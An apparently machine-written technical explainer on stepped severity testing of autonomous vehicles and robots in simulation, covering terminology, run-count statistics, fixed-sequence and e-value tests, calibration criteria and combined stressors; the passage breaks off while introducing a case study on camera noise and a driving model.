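# Finding the edge of an autonomous system's safe operating range by raising simulated stress until it fails

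## What the test measures and the terms it uses

A stepped severity test measures how much disturbance an autonomous system can take before it stops behaving safely. The tester runs the system in a simulator and worsens one condition in steps. The test ends when the system first breaks a rule that the tester set in advance, and the tester records the last step the system passed. A developer can then cite that step as evidence of where the system may safely operate.

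In a simple example, a simulated car steers using a single forward camera. With clean images, it stays in its lane. The tester then sends it down the same road repeatedly, adding random speckle to every frame and making the speckle heavier on each run. At the lightest setting, the car still stays in its lane. At the third, it weaves but keeps between the lines, and at the fourth, it drifts off the road. The tester stops and records the third setting. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that runs this loop with more than 30 kinds of image disturbance, starting each at low intensity and raising it until the car fails or the intensity reaches its maximum.

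### The vocabulary

The *system under test* is the controller, planner or whole vehicle whose behaviour the tester examines. In the example, it is the neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety rules generally concern the system and its environment together. A rule against hitting pedestrians, for instance, involves both the car and the pedestrians. A limit that a tester finds on an empty, gently curving road therefore depends on that road as much as on the car.

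A *stressor* is a condition the tester can worsen, such as image noise, a delay between sensing and acting, lost data or fog. A *severity level* is one setting of a stressor on a scale from mild to harsh. Some scales have physical units, like milliseconds of delay. Others are ranks from 1 to 5, so a 3 for fog can't be compared directly with a 3 for blur.

The *safety criterion* is a pass-or-fail rule on behaviour. It can be absolute, such as Corso and colleagues' rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. When chance affects the outcome, the rule is more often a rate, such as a collision in at most 1% of runs. Some criteria measure safety only indirectly. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested an Nvidia driving model on noisy video and passed it if its average path error stayed below 1.15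 times the error on clean video. For lane keeping, where the clean error was 1.31 metres, the limit was about 1.51 metres. An average can hide a few very bad plans among many good ones, so passing this test is weaker evidence of safety than passing a rule about collisions.

A *calibration criterion* concerns what the system reports about itself: its stated confidence must match how often it is right. If a drone's monitor announces a 20% risk of collision on a hundred occasions, about twenty of them should end in a collision. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies to robots' risk scores. The tester sorts *n* predictions into *B* bins of equal size, compares the stated risk with the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

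$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a monitor's predictions fall into two bins of 100. In the first bin, the predicted collision risk is 5%, and 5 cases end in collision. In the second, the predicted risk is 30%, and 50 cases end in collision. The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 0 and 0.20, which average to an error of 0.10. A tester who allows an error of up to 0.05 would fail the monitor at that severity.

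Other calibration criteria use coverage, the share of cases in which a stated range of uncertainty contains the true value. *SCORE* (2026), on drone flight in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, sets a coverage target of 0.90 and checks whether it still holds at a severity level left out of the calibration data. The target held on the available data, though *SCORE* treats this only as a check that its simulator is consistent. Calibration needs its own criterion because a car can stay in its lane even when its confidence estimates have become meaningless, and many designs use those estimates to decide when to slow down or hand over control.

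The *severity boundary* is the severity at which the system stops meeting the criterion. A stepped test can only place it between two levels. If the car passes at a noise setting of 50 and fails at 70, the boundary lies between the two, and the tester records 50. If the car passes at every level, the boundary lies beyond the end of the scale, as it did for several manoeuvres in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's data. This method also assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that a system that fails at one severity also fails at every higher one. Mullins (2018), in a dissertation on testing autonomous systems, used a broader, related idea called the "performance boundary", meaning a place among the possible test settings where a small change in the set-up produces a large change in what the vehicle does.

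A boundary can move when something other than the stressor changes. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports flights of real quadrotors with increasing damage to the propeller blades. The autonomous drone lost control consistently near 30% damage, but occasionally did so at 15% in demanding flight conditions. A similar drone, with a human pilot and flight software that relies less on the accelerometers, could still hover at 55%. A statement that the drone tolerates 30% blade damage should therefore also name the software and the kind of flying.

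Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it senses next. In a *closed-loop test* they do, so a simulated car that drifts half a metre to the left then sees the lane from a new angle, and the error may grow or the car may correct it. An *open-loop test* only scores the system's outputs on recorded data. In their open-loop test, Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise to 1,996 clips of real driving and compared the model's planned path with the recorded one, so a bad plan never affected the car's movement. Leonhard and colleagues call the two modes online and offline, and their tool supports both. Open-loop scoring misses recoveries as well as slow drift that builds up into a crash, so an open-loop limit may be too generous or too strict, and a closed-loop test is needed to tell which.

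The last term, *operational design domain* (ODD), comes from regulation and standards. It means the stated set of conditions under which an automated system is meant to work safely. Guidance from the University of York takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, and includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day among the conditions. One example, from the glossary entry *operational design domain*, is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. In SAE J3016, the conditions are those for which engineers *designed* the feature. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who start from the automotive safety standard ISO 21448, instead describe them as conditions under which someone has *validated* safe operation. A severity boundary is mostly relevant to validation, because it can show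 that a design claim about fog or sensor noise was too optimistic. Turning the boundary into an ODD entry requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How much, how often, and which failure

People who ask whether the simulated car is safe in noisy conditions may want to know how much noise it tolerates, how often it will leave its lane in service, or which failure is most likely. Each question needs its own experiment, and the answer to one cannot be converted into an answer to another.

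A stepped severity test shows where on a scale a system starts to fail. For example, a car might keep its lane at a noise setting of 50 and lose it at 70. The test doesn't measure how likely those noise levels are in real driving. The same result leaves a comfortable margin if a fleet's cameras never produce noise above 20, but is alarming if heavy rain pushes them to 60 every other week.

*Random sampling*, also called Monte Carlo testing, gives a rate. The tester draws conditions from a probability distribution that describes service, without using earlier results to choose the next draw, and counts failures. Three lane departures in 10,000 simulated drives give an estimate of 0.03%. Corso and colleagues write the quantity as

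$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\bigr]$$

where *x* is a sequence of disturbances, *f(x)* is what then happens in the simulator, and *ψ* is the safety rule. The bracket equals 1 when the rule is broken and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure rate. They call this estimate important for acceptance and certification. It is also expensive for a good system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that plain sampling makes no effort to reach failures and may need a very large number of simulations to meet one. And the estimate is only as good as the distribution behind it: if the tester's model of the weather has too little rain in it, the rate comes out too low.

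*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, often by reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward). In the same notation, it looks for the *x* with the greatest probability *p(x)* among all those that break the rule. Probability matters because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a failure is almost always possible in many settings. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it, and a tester learns little about the system from failures of that sort.

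Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) add in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to each failure individually, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. For example, if the most likely path to a crash has a probability of one in a million, and ten thousand other paths are each half as likely, the total chance of a crash is about 0.5%. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that the search needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and that it can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones.

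Corso and colleagues organise their survey around three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. They do not treat stress tolerance as a separate task. The closest task is falsification, which they say can also help to find regions where a system operates safely. One could describe a stepped severity test as falsification along a single line, starting at the mildest level and recording the last level the system passes.

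*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) treats tolerance formally. It defines the "breaking point" of a strategy as the smallest number of disturbances that makes it miss its requirement. In its example, a drone can fly to its target close to some trees or keep a buffer from them. Both routes succeed in still air, but a gust at the wrong moment can make the route by the trees fail. The paper argues that probabilistic noise models average out this fragility, while assuming a fully hostile environment is too pessimistic and rules out efficient routes unnecessarily. The breaking point can differ between the worst case and the average. In one worked example it is 2 in the worst case but 1.1 on average, because an adversary who always strikes once needs to strike a second time only occasionally. A stepped test addresses much the same question, but it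 grades the strength of disturbances instead of counting them. The paper's algorithms also need an explicit model of the system, which someone testing a large neural network in a simulator seldom has.

### Two meanings of one name

In ordinary English, "adaptive stress testing" would describe the stepped procedure reasonably well. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) explains stress testing in general as eliciting failures to judge robustness, which a stepped test does. The test is also adaptive in a weak sense, because the tester uses each result to decide whether to continue.

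The established meaning of AST is nevertheless the search for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues trace the method to their 2015 work and developed it on aircraft collision avoidance software. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026) still uses the name in that sense. Lee and colleagues list sweeps over a few parameters, the family that includes the stepped test, among the existing methods that AST is meant to improve on.

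People who run the stepped procedure rarely call it by this name. Leonhard and colleagues call it "greedy testing". In software engineering, *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a "multi-rate sweep", which sends a server more and more queries per second and takes the server's capacity to be the highest rate at which it still meets all its service targets. The sweep follows the same logic and has the same weakness, which is that its result can be no more precise than the spacing between levels.

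An example from chip testing comes closest to combining the two meanings. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) uses a search algorithm from the AST literature to choose the voltage, current, temperature and duration of each successive stage in a simulated wear test. The stress is literal and the choice of each level is adaptive. However, the aim is to wear the chip enough to measure its ageing without destroying it, and the output is a test plan that doesn't include a tolerance limit. AST is also easily confused with ASTAA, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* that feeds software abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range sensor readings, until the software behaves unsafely.

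### Older relatives

The stepped test is much older than autonomous vehicles. Reliability engineers have long run accelerated life tests, in which extra heat or voltage makes a part wear out sooner than in normal use. Elhagrasy and colleagues credit Nelson with the foundational methods for designing these tests, including how to divide the test units among stress levels. In the step-stress version, the engineer raises the stress on a single part in steps, holding each level for a fixed time, until the part breaks. A part that breaks at the fifth level has already been through the other four, so the engineer has to separate the effect of the last level from accumulated damage. A simulator can avoid this problem by starting every level with an undamaged car.

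Researchers who measure hearing and other senses use an up-down method. The tester plays a tone, makes it fainter each time the listener hears it and louder each time the listener misses it, and estimates the threshold from the levels around which the answers keep reversing. Adaptive exams work similarly. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025) describes a system that gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, for a set number of questions. Because the up-down method crosses the threshold many times, one chance response has little effect on the estimate, whereas a stepped test with a single run per level can end early because of one chance failure. However, the simplest up-down rule settles around the level where the listener succeeds half the time, so it is unsuitable for a safety criterion of 1%.

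Control engineers can often calculate the edge without running a trial. For a feedback loop with a simple linear model, they can calculate the gain margin, which is the factor by which the loop's amplification can grow before it becomes unstable, and the delay margin, which is the extra delay it can absorb. The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, the frequency at which a signal has the same amplitude after one trip around the loop. With a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, the delay margin is about 0.21 seconds. A tester who instead added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds would see the loop stay stable at 200 milliseconds and become unstable at 250.

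That agreement holds only while the model is accurate. Van Beers and colleagues emphasize that limits calculated from a model become invalid once damage has changed the real machine. Stressors can also be linked. On their drones, the filters that keep propeller vibration out of the feedback signal add delay, so making a drone more tolerant of noise reduces how much further delay it can tolerate.

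## The stepped procedure, worked through with numbers

When no reliable model of the system exists, the tester has to find the margin by running the system. The procedure is short, but three of its five steps come before the first run:

1. Choose one stressor and hold every other condition fixed.
2. List the severity levels, mildest first.
3. Set the criterion, the number of runs per level, and the number of failures a level may contain and still pass.
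4. Run the levels in order.
5. Stop at the first level that fails, and report it together with the last level that passed.

Pilot runs are a sensible way to choose the stress levels, but they shouldn't count towards the result. A setting can look good in the pilot partly by chance, and reusing the pilot data carries that chance into the result. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) measured this effect on synthetic data, where an algorithm picked one stress rule out of nineteen. At a sample size of 1,000, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.6% of the time when the same data served for choosing and confirming, and 93.6% when separate halves did. The loss is modest, but fresh runs are easy to produce in a simulator.

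The tester should also check that the simulator delivers each stress level on the list. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of robot arms driven by language models, requested camera delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.50 seconds. The simulator had stored too little history to supply them, so the robot received a picture that was wrong by the same 2.5 cm at all three levels. A stepped test on that scale would have recorded a tolerance of 1.5 seconds, even though the robot never experienced a delay that long.

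The report should include the first fail as well as the last pass because there may be no largest tolerable severity. Grover and colleagues give the example of a strategy that survives any average number of disturbances below 2.5 but fails at 2.5, so they define the breaking point in terms of the severities at which a strategy fails.

### A braking car

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres. It detects the obstacle at 50 metres on average, and the true distance at detection varies from run to run with a Gaussian error of standard deviation σ = 3 m. Between detection and braking there is a delay τ, during which the car covers another 20τ metres. It hits the obstacle whenever it detects it closer than 33.3 + 20τ metres, so the collision probability is

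$$p(\tau) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{20\tau - 16.7}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The stressor is the delay, which the tester raises from 0.1 s to 1.0 s in ten steps of 0.1 s. The criterion is a collision probability of at most 1%. Setting *p* to 1% gives a true severity boundary of 0.48 s, so the best result this test can produce is a last pass at 0.4 s and a first fail at 0.5 s.

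The tester doesn't know the formula and sees only collisions. The table shows the true risk at five of the levels and the chance that the level passes under each of two rules.

| Delay | True collision probability | Passes with at most 1 collision in 100 runs | Passes with 0 collisions in 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.001% | almost always | 99.6% |
| 0.3 s | 0.019% | almost always | 95% |
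| 0.4 s | 0.19% | 98% | 56% |
| 0.5 s | 1.3% | 62% | 1.9% |
| 0.6 s | 6.0% | 1.5% | practically never |

### How many runs a level needs

The rule in the third column, which allows one collision in 100 runs, is far too loose because it compares the observed rate directly with the 1% limit and makes no allowance for chance. A car with a true risk of 1.3% has one collision or none in 100 runs about 62% of the time, and the whole stepped test ends at 0.5 s or beyond in about 61% of attempts.

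A stricter rule asks how likely the result would be if the level were just bad enough to fail. That probability is the p-value, and for pass-or-fail runs Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, give it exactly. With *S* failures in *n* runs and a tolerated failure rate α,

$$p\text{-value} = \sum_{j=0}^{S}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

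A level passes at 95% confidence if this p-value is at most 0.05. With no failures, the sum reduces to 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 299. In quality engineering, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* likewise equates 299 clean tests with 95% confidence of 99% reliability. One collision in 100 runs gives a p-value of 0.74, which is no evidence of safety.

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a more general p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that works for any score between 0 and 1. For the braking car, it would require 14,979 clean runs per level instead of 299. They recommend the exact version when the outcome is binary, such as whether the car collides.

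With the 299-run rule, the stepped test ends at 0.4 s about 52% of the time, at 0.3 s about 41%, at 0.5 s or beyond about 1%, and earlier than 0.3 s in the remaining 6%. The test therefore often ends too early, which is wasteful, but rarely ends too late, which is dangerous. The last pass in the reported bracket deserves more trust than the first fail, because the last pass is backed by statistical evidence, while the first fail may be a good level that had one unlucky run. The true boundary lies inside the bracket only about half the time. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a similar unevenness when they resampled their driving clips. One manoeuvre kept its higher noise limit in 97.5% of resamples, and another in only 56.2%.

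More runs help if the rule also allows some failures. A tester can allow one collision in 473 runs, or five in 1,049, at the same 95% confidence. With five allowed, the test ends at 0.4 s about 98% of the time, but each level that passes needs three and a half times as many runs as it would with none allowed.

### Why stopping at the first fail keeps the error at 5%

Ten levels mean up to ten tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a level that is only just bad, so one would expect the errors to add up. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. With ten levels, each test gets 0.5%, and the number of clean runs needed per level rises from 299 to 528.

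A stepped test, which statisticians call *fixed-sequence testing*, doesn't need the correction. Here a level is bad if its true risk exceeds 1%. Because the test stops at the first fail, the system can't pass any bad level without passing the first one in the list. The chance of passing that level is at most 5%, so the chance of passing any bad level is also at most 5%, however many levels the list has. In the braking example the chance is about 1%, because 0.5 s is clearly worse than the limit and the test often stops before reaching it.

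Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues use this method in *Learn then Test* (2021) to choose settings for machine-learning models, and they stress that the order has to be fixed without looking at the data. Any order fixed this way keeps the error under control, though with a poor one the procedure stops early and finds little. The guarantee also holds without monotonicity if the tester claims only the levels that passed, but extending the claim to an untested level such as 0.35 s requires monotonicity.

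The proof also holds when the tests are correlated. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on power grid checks, explains that only one test matters for the error, so its relation to the others is irrelevant. This is useful in a simulator, where the tester can replay the same 299 scenes at every level.

Suppose the tester wants finer resolution and raises the delay in steps of 0.01 s. If each level uses fresh scenes, an unlucky collision could end the test at any of the forty levels up to 0.4 s. The test gets past 0.4 s only about 6% of the time and typically stops near 0.34 s. If every level reuses the same scenes, a scene with no collision at 0.4 s also had none at any shorter delay, so the chance of passing 0.4 s stays at 56% however fine the steps. Reusing scenes does raise the chance of wrongly passing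 0.5 s, from 1.0% to 1.9% with steps of 0.1 s, but this is still well under the limit.

Retrying a failed level breaks the guarantee. A level just above the 1% limit passes 5% of the time with one attempt, 14% with three, and 40% with ten. Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has a section on the fixed-sequence method, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as calling the extraction of a positive result from a failed study "data-dredging".

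A tester who expects to want a second attempt can plan for it from the start by limiting each attempt to a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which requires 368 clean runs per attempt instead of 299. If engineers repair the car after a fail, the repaired car is a new system under test and should start again from the first level with fresh scenes.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer another way to protect against an unlucky early stop, by starting the sequence at several points and dividing the 5% among them. Starting at both 0.1 s and 0.4 s also takes 368 clean runs per level, and a chance collision at 0.2 s no longer prevents the tester from learning about 0.4 s.

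### Run counts against a grid, bisection and random sampling

A stepped test that fails at 0.5 s uses five levels, or 1,495 runs if the tester completes every level. But under the zero-collision rule, a level ends at its first collision. At 0.5 s, the first collision takes about 75 runs on average, and the whole test averages about 1,140 runs.

| Method | Runs if every tested level is completed | Average, ending a level at its first collision | Main assumption |
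|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped test | 1,495 | 1,140 | Order fixed in advance; monotonicity between levels |
| Full grid, ten levels | 5,280 | 1,990 | None about order |
| Bisection | 1,748 | 1,200 | Monotonicity across the whole scale |
| Uniform random sampling | 2,990 | 2,990 | A known shape for the risk curve |

All figures are for the braking car. For the first three methods, the chance of wrongly passing a level is held to 5%. The stepped row is for a test that reaches 0.5 s, and its average includes attempts that stop sooner.

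The full grid runs all ten levels regardless of the results. The stepped test needs fewer runs because its fixed order makes the stricter 528-run rule unnecessary. Skipping the levels after the first fail saves very few runs, since at 0.8 s the car crashes in about two runs out of five and the level is over almost at once. Without a correction, the grid would average about 1,220 runs, hardly more than the stepped test. With the correction, it takes 850 or so more runs than the stepped test, but it shows the tester the whole scale, including any harsh level that passes after a milder one has failed. The extra runs are worthwhile if there is reason to doubt monotonicity.

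Bisection starts in the middle, at 0.5 s, and halves the remaining range after each result, moving here to 0.2 s, 0.3 s and 0.4 s. It visits at most four of the ten levels. But because a fail no longer ends the test, several bad levels can get a chance to pass, so the 5% has to be split among the four steps. That raises the requirement to 437 clean runs per level, which cancels the advantage of visiting fewer levels. Bisection does need fewer runs on fine scales. With steps of 0.01 s, a stepped test has to complete as many as 49 levels, or 14,651 runs, while bisection needs seven levels and at most 3,444 runs. For every level it skips, bisection relies on monotonicity, which some systems violate.

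Uniform random sampling draws a new delay between 0 and 1 s for every run. About 18% of runs end in a collision, nearly all of them at long delays already considered unsafe. In 1,495 runs, the tester would see about 264 collisions, only one of them at a delay below 0.5 s. Sorting the runs into bands by delay doesn't locate the boundary. The band from 0.4 to 0.5 s has an average risk of 0.6%, which meets the 1% criterion, but the upper end of the band does not. To locate the boundary, the tester has to fit a curve through all the results, and the accuracy of the answer depends on whether the curve has the right shape.

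Testers can instead estimate a crash rate by drawing delays from the distribution seen in service. If real delays average 0.2 s with a standard deviation of 0.05 s, the car collides about once in 32,000 encounters.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A fixed number of runs is awkward when each simulation is slow. After one collision in 299 runs, the tester may want to continue to 473 runs, where one collision is allowed, and after a second collision to 628, where two are allowed. Each rule on its own would pass a level just above the limit no more than 5% of the time, but using them in succession raises that to about 9.3%. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot controllers, warns that adaptive stopping inflates false positives in this way unless the test corrects for it, and notes that the same effect underlies many forms of p-hacking in science.

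*E-values* are one such correction. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the level is bad. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the level is good, at odds that would be fair or worse if the level were bad. If the level is bad, then by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the total after every run and pass the level as soon as it reaches 20.

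Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, update the total after each observation as

$$E_{t} = E_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda(\alpha - Z_{t-1})\bigr]$$

where *Z* is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated failure rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. In their example α is 10% and λ is 0.5. Each clean trial multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55, so 62 clean trials in a row are enough to exceed 20.

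For the braking car, α is 1%. The largest bet allowed multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99 after each clean run and reduces it to zero at the first collision. The evidence reaches 20 after 299 clean runs, so the zero-failure rule is itself an e-value test that places the largest bet on every run. A more careful bet, with λ ≈ 0.81, multiplies the evidence by 1.008 after a clean run and by 0.2 after a collision. It needs 373 clean runs rather than 299, but a collision adds 200 clean runs to that total instead of ending the level.

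The test also needs a rule for failing a level. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that an e-value test built from likelihood ratios, as this one is, matches Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test with its lower limit removed. The tester can restore that limit and fail a level when the evidence falls to 1/20. A level with a true risk of 0.2% then fails by mistake at most 5% of the time. With this rule, the stepped test on the braking car ends at 0.4 s in more than nine attempts out of ten and takes about 2,000 runs. The fixed rule of five collisions in 1,049 runs is slightly more reliable but takes about 4,600 runs.

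Roboticists have measured savings of this kind when comparing two controllers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports 25% to 35% fewer trials than with fixed batches, a saving of roughly 500 to 700 simulations. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets the error rate and a maximum number of trials beforehand, so a borderline comparison can't run forever. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes a version of *Learn then Test* that uses e-values to discard poor candidate settings early, for cases where testing each setting requires a large network simulation or a field trial.

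Trakas and colleagues apply e-values to an ordered list of safety margins, which is similar to a list of severity levels. Their robot has a safety filter, software that overrides a planned move if it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. The filter keeps a margin to allow for errors in its model of the robot. A larger margin is always at least as safe against those errors, so evidence for one margin also counts for every larger one. A single threshold of 1/δ therefore works for the whole list, where δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate. When they repeat the tests over time, they give each repetition a smaller share of the error budget, starting with just under half for the first.

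A certificate can stop being valid when conditions change. In a simulation with synthetic stock prices, one margin was certified on day 725 but later became inadequate. The controller therefore adds a buffer for possible increases in risk, which requires known limits on how quickly conditions can change.

### Adding a calibration criterion

Suppose the car also reports a 90% interval for the distance to the obstacle, which its engineers built for an error of 2 m. The interval extends 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 m on either side of the estimate. If the actual error rises to 2.5 m, the interval contains the true distance only 81% of the time, and at 3 m only 73%.

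This does not show up in the collision record. With a delay of 0.2 s and an error of 3 m, the car crashes about once in 80,000 encounters. The collision risk would not exceed 1% until the error reached 5.4 m, and by then the "90%" interval would cover about 45%. If the tester raises sensor error in steps and requires at least 85% coverage, calibration fails just below 2.3 m, which is less than half the error that the collision criterion allows.

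*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes two changes to the standard calibration tests when they are used as a pass-or-fail rule. The first is to reject only overconfidence, since intervals that are too wide just make the system cautious. The second is to allow a small tolerance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, because without it a test with enough data will reject even a trivial miscalibration.

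Valentin's tests assume that the system is calibrated unless the data show otherwise. For a stepped severity test, that puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. With 100 samples, a one-sided test of this type at the 5% level passes a system when at least 85 intervals contain the truth, and a system with 81% coverage does that about one time in five. Fewer samples make passing even easier. The tester can reverse the burden by treating coverage below 85% as the hypothesis to refute. With 299 scenes, a system then passes only if at least 265 intervals contain the true distance. A system with 81% coverage passes less than once in 1,000 attempts, while one with 90% coverage passes about 81% of the time. The tester can require a level to pass both the collision and the calibration rule without dividing the 5% between them, because a level that is bad on either count must pass the test for that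 count, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Valentin also ran what amounts to a short stepped test. A simulated robot estimated its position with a filter that did not account for a steady drift, and an e-value monitor checked whether the filter's 90% intervals contained the true position 90% of the time. Within 500 steps, the monitor raised an alarm in none of 20 runs at half the baseline drift, 3 of 20 at the baseline, and 9 of 20 at twice the baseline. Alarms became more frequent as drift increased, but 11 of the 20 runs at the highest drift produced none, so the absence of an alarm over 500 steps is weak evidence of calibration. The readings come from one continuous drive and depend on each other, so Valentin chose a sequential test over one that treats them as independent samples.

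Coverage also misses some errors. If a sensor places obstacles 1.5 m too far away on average, with a spread of 1.2 m around that, its ±3.29 m interval still contains the truth 93% of the time. Valentin accepts some insensitivity to bias in the one-sided test because the uncertainty range remains reliable. But consistently overestimating distance is itself dangerous for a car that brakes on the central estimate, so the collision criterion has to catch this error. Averages can also hide a system that is too cautious when it reports high uncertainty and overconfident when it reports low uncertainty. To detect this, Valentin groups the cases by reported uncertainty and tests each group separately.

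Coverage requirements are already used commercially outside robotics. Energinet, the Danish grid operator, requires that the reserve electricity companies offer have at most a 10% chance of falling short. *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation in ancillary service markets* (Pipada Sunil Kumar, Pourmousavi and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting methods against that rule. The more conservative methods met it under normal simulated conditions, but coverage fell as the researchers disturbed the load, solar and price inputs more strongly.

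Physical robots show a similar loss. *ELLIPSE* (2026) sent a robot over stairs with aggressive turns and zigzags. Of the prediction regions compared, those calibrated only on clean demonstrations were the smallest and had the worst coverage. Adding varied data to the calibration improved coverage considerably, mainly by making the regions much larger.

Testing each component separately isn't enough either. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) combined two navigation modules whose individual uncertainty estimates were correct. When their errors were strongly correlated but the planner assumed they were independent, collisions rose from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 trials. Estimating the correlation from joint data restored coverage to about its 95% target. Unlike the braking car, this robot's planner acts on the stated uncertainty, so poor calibration leads directly to crashes. The criterion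 should apply to the final estimate the planner uses.

### Adding a second stressor

So far the sensor error has stayed at 3 m while the delay increased. If both can vary, the 1% criterion becomes a condition on the pair. The collision probability is at most 1% when (20τ − 16.7)/σ is at most −2.33, the point below which 1% of a bell curve lies. Rearranged, this gives

$$20\tau + 2.33\,\sigma \le 16.7$$

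with τ in seconds and σ in metres. Delay and noise draw on the same 16.7 metres of spare distance, and each extra metre of sensor error uses up as much of it as 0.12 s of delay.

A delay of 0.4 seconds with negligible noise uses 8 metres and passes. A sensor error of 5 metres with no delay uses 11.6 metres and also passes, with a collision probability of about 0.04%. Together they need 19.6 metres, and the car crashes in 4.2% of encounters, four times the limit.

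Separate stepped tests for delay and noise would miss their combined effect. With small enough steps, the tests would find limits of about 0.83 s for delay and 7.2 m for noise. Someone who assumed that both limits hold at once would accept a rectangle of conditions, but the safe region is a triangle that covers only half of it. At the rectangle's far corner, where both stressors are at their individual limits, the car crashes half the time.

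The boundary is straight in this simple example because delay and noise each reduce the same distance. In other systems, combined stresses can cause a greater loss than the sum of their separate losses. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026), a simulated two-legged walker under compound uncertainty did worse than the sum of the individual effects predicted, by 413 units of the study's loss measure. *Alpha* therefore includes a condition with several faults at once alongside its single-fault tests.

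A tester can map the boundary with several stepped tests of delay, each at a different fixed noise. At 1, 3 and 5 m of noise, the car's true delay limits are 0.72, 0.48 and 0.25 s. Each test has its own first bad level, so the 5% has to cover all three, which raises the requirement from 299 clean runs per level to 408. Alternatively, the tester can raise both stressors together along one path fixed in advance. This keeps the requirement at 299 runs but finds only the point where the path crosses the boundary. Each further stressor multiplies the number of separate tests, and a tester with more than two or three stressors usually needs a search algorithm that selects the settings to test.

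## Camera noise and a driving model: separate limits for separate manoeuvres

The braking car had one task, so one limit on delay was enough to describe it. A car in traffic also follows other vehicles, waits at lights and edges past parked vans, and the same camera noise could ruin one of these manoeuvres while barely affecting another. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, looked for separate noise limits in the company's Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's paper on the model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), it takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It outputs a path of 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds, with a short written explanation such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead."

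### Noise on 1,996 recorded drives

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 clips of real driving, once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances, which gave them 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed runs. Two disturbances changed the brightness, two added fog, and four added Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The standard deviation of that shift, σ, was 10, 30, 50 or 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. *Lost in Fog*, an earlier paper by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) on the same clips, compares 10 to the ordinary noise of a camera chip and 70 to severe amplification in low light.

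The score is the *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the places where the recorded car actually went:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

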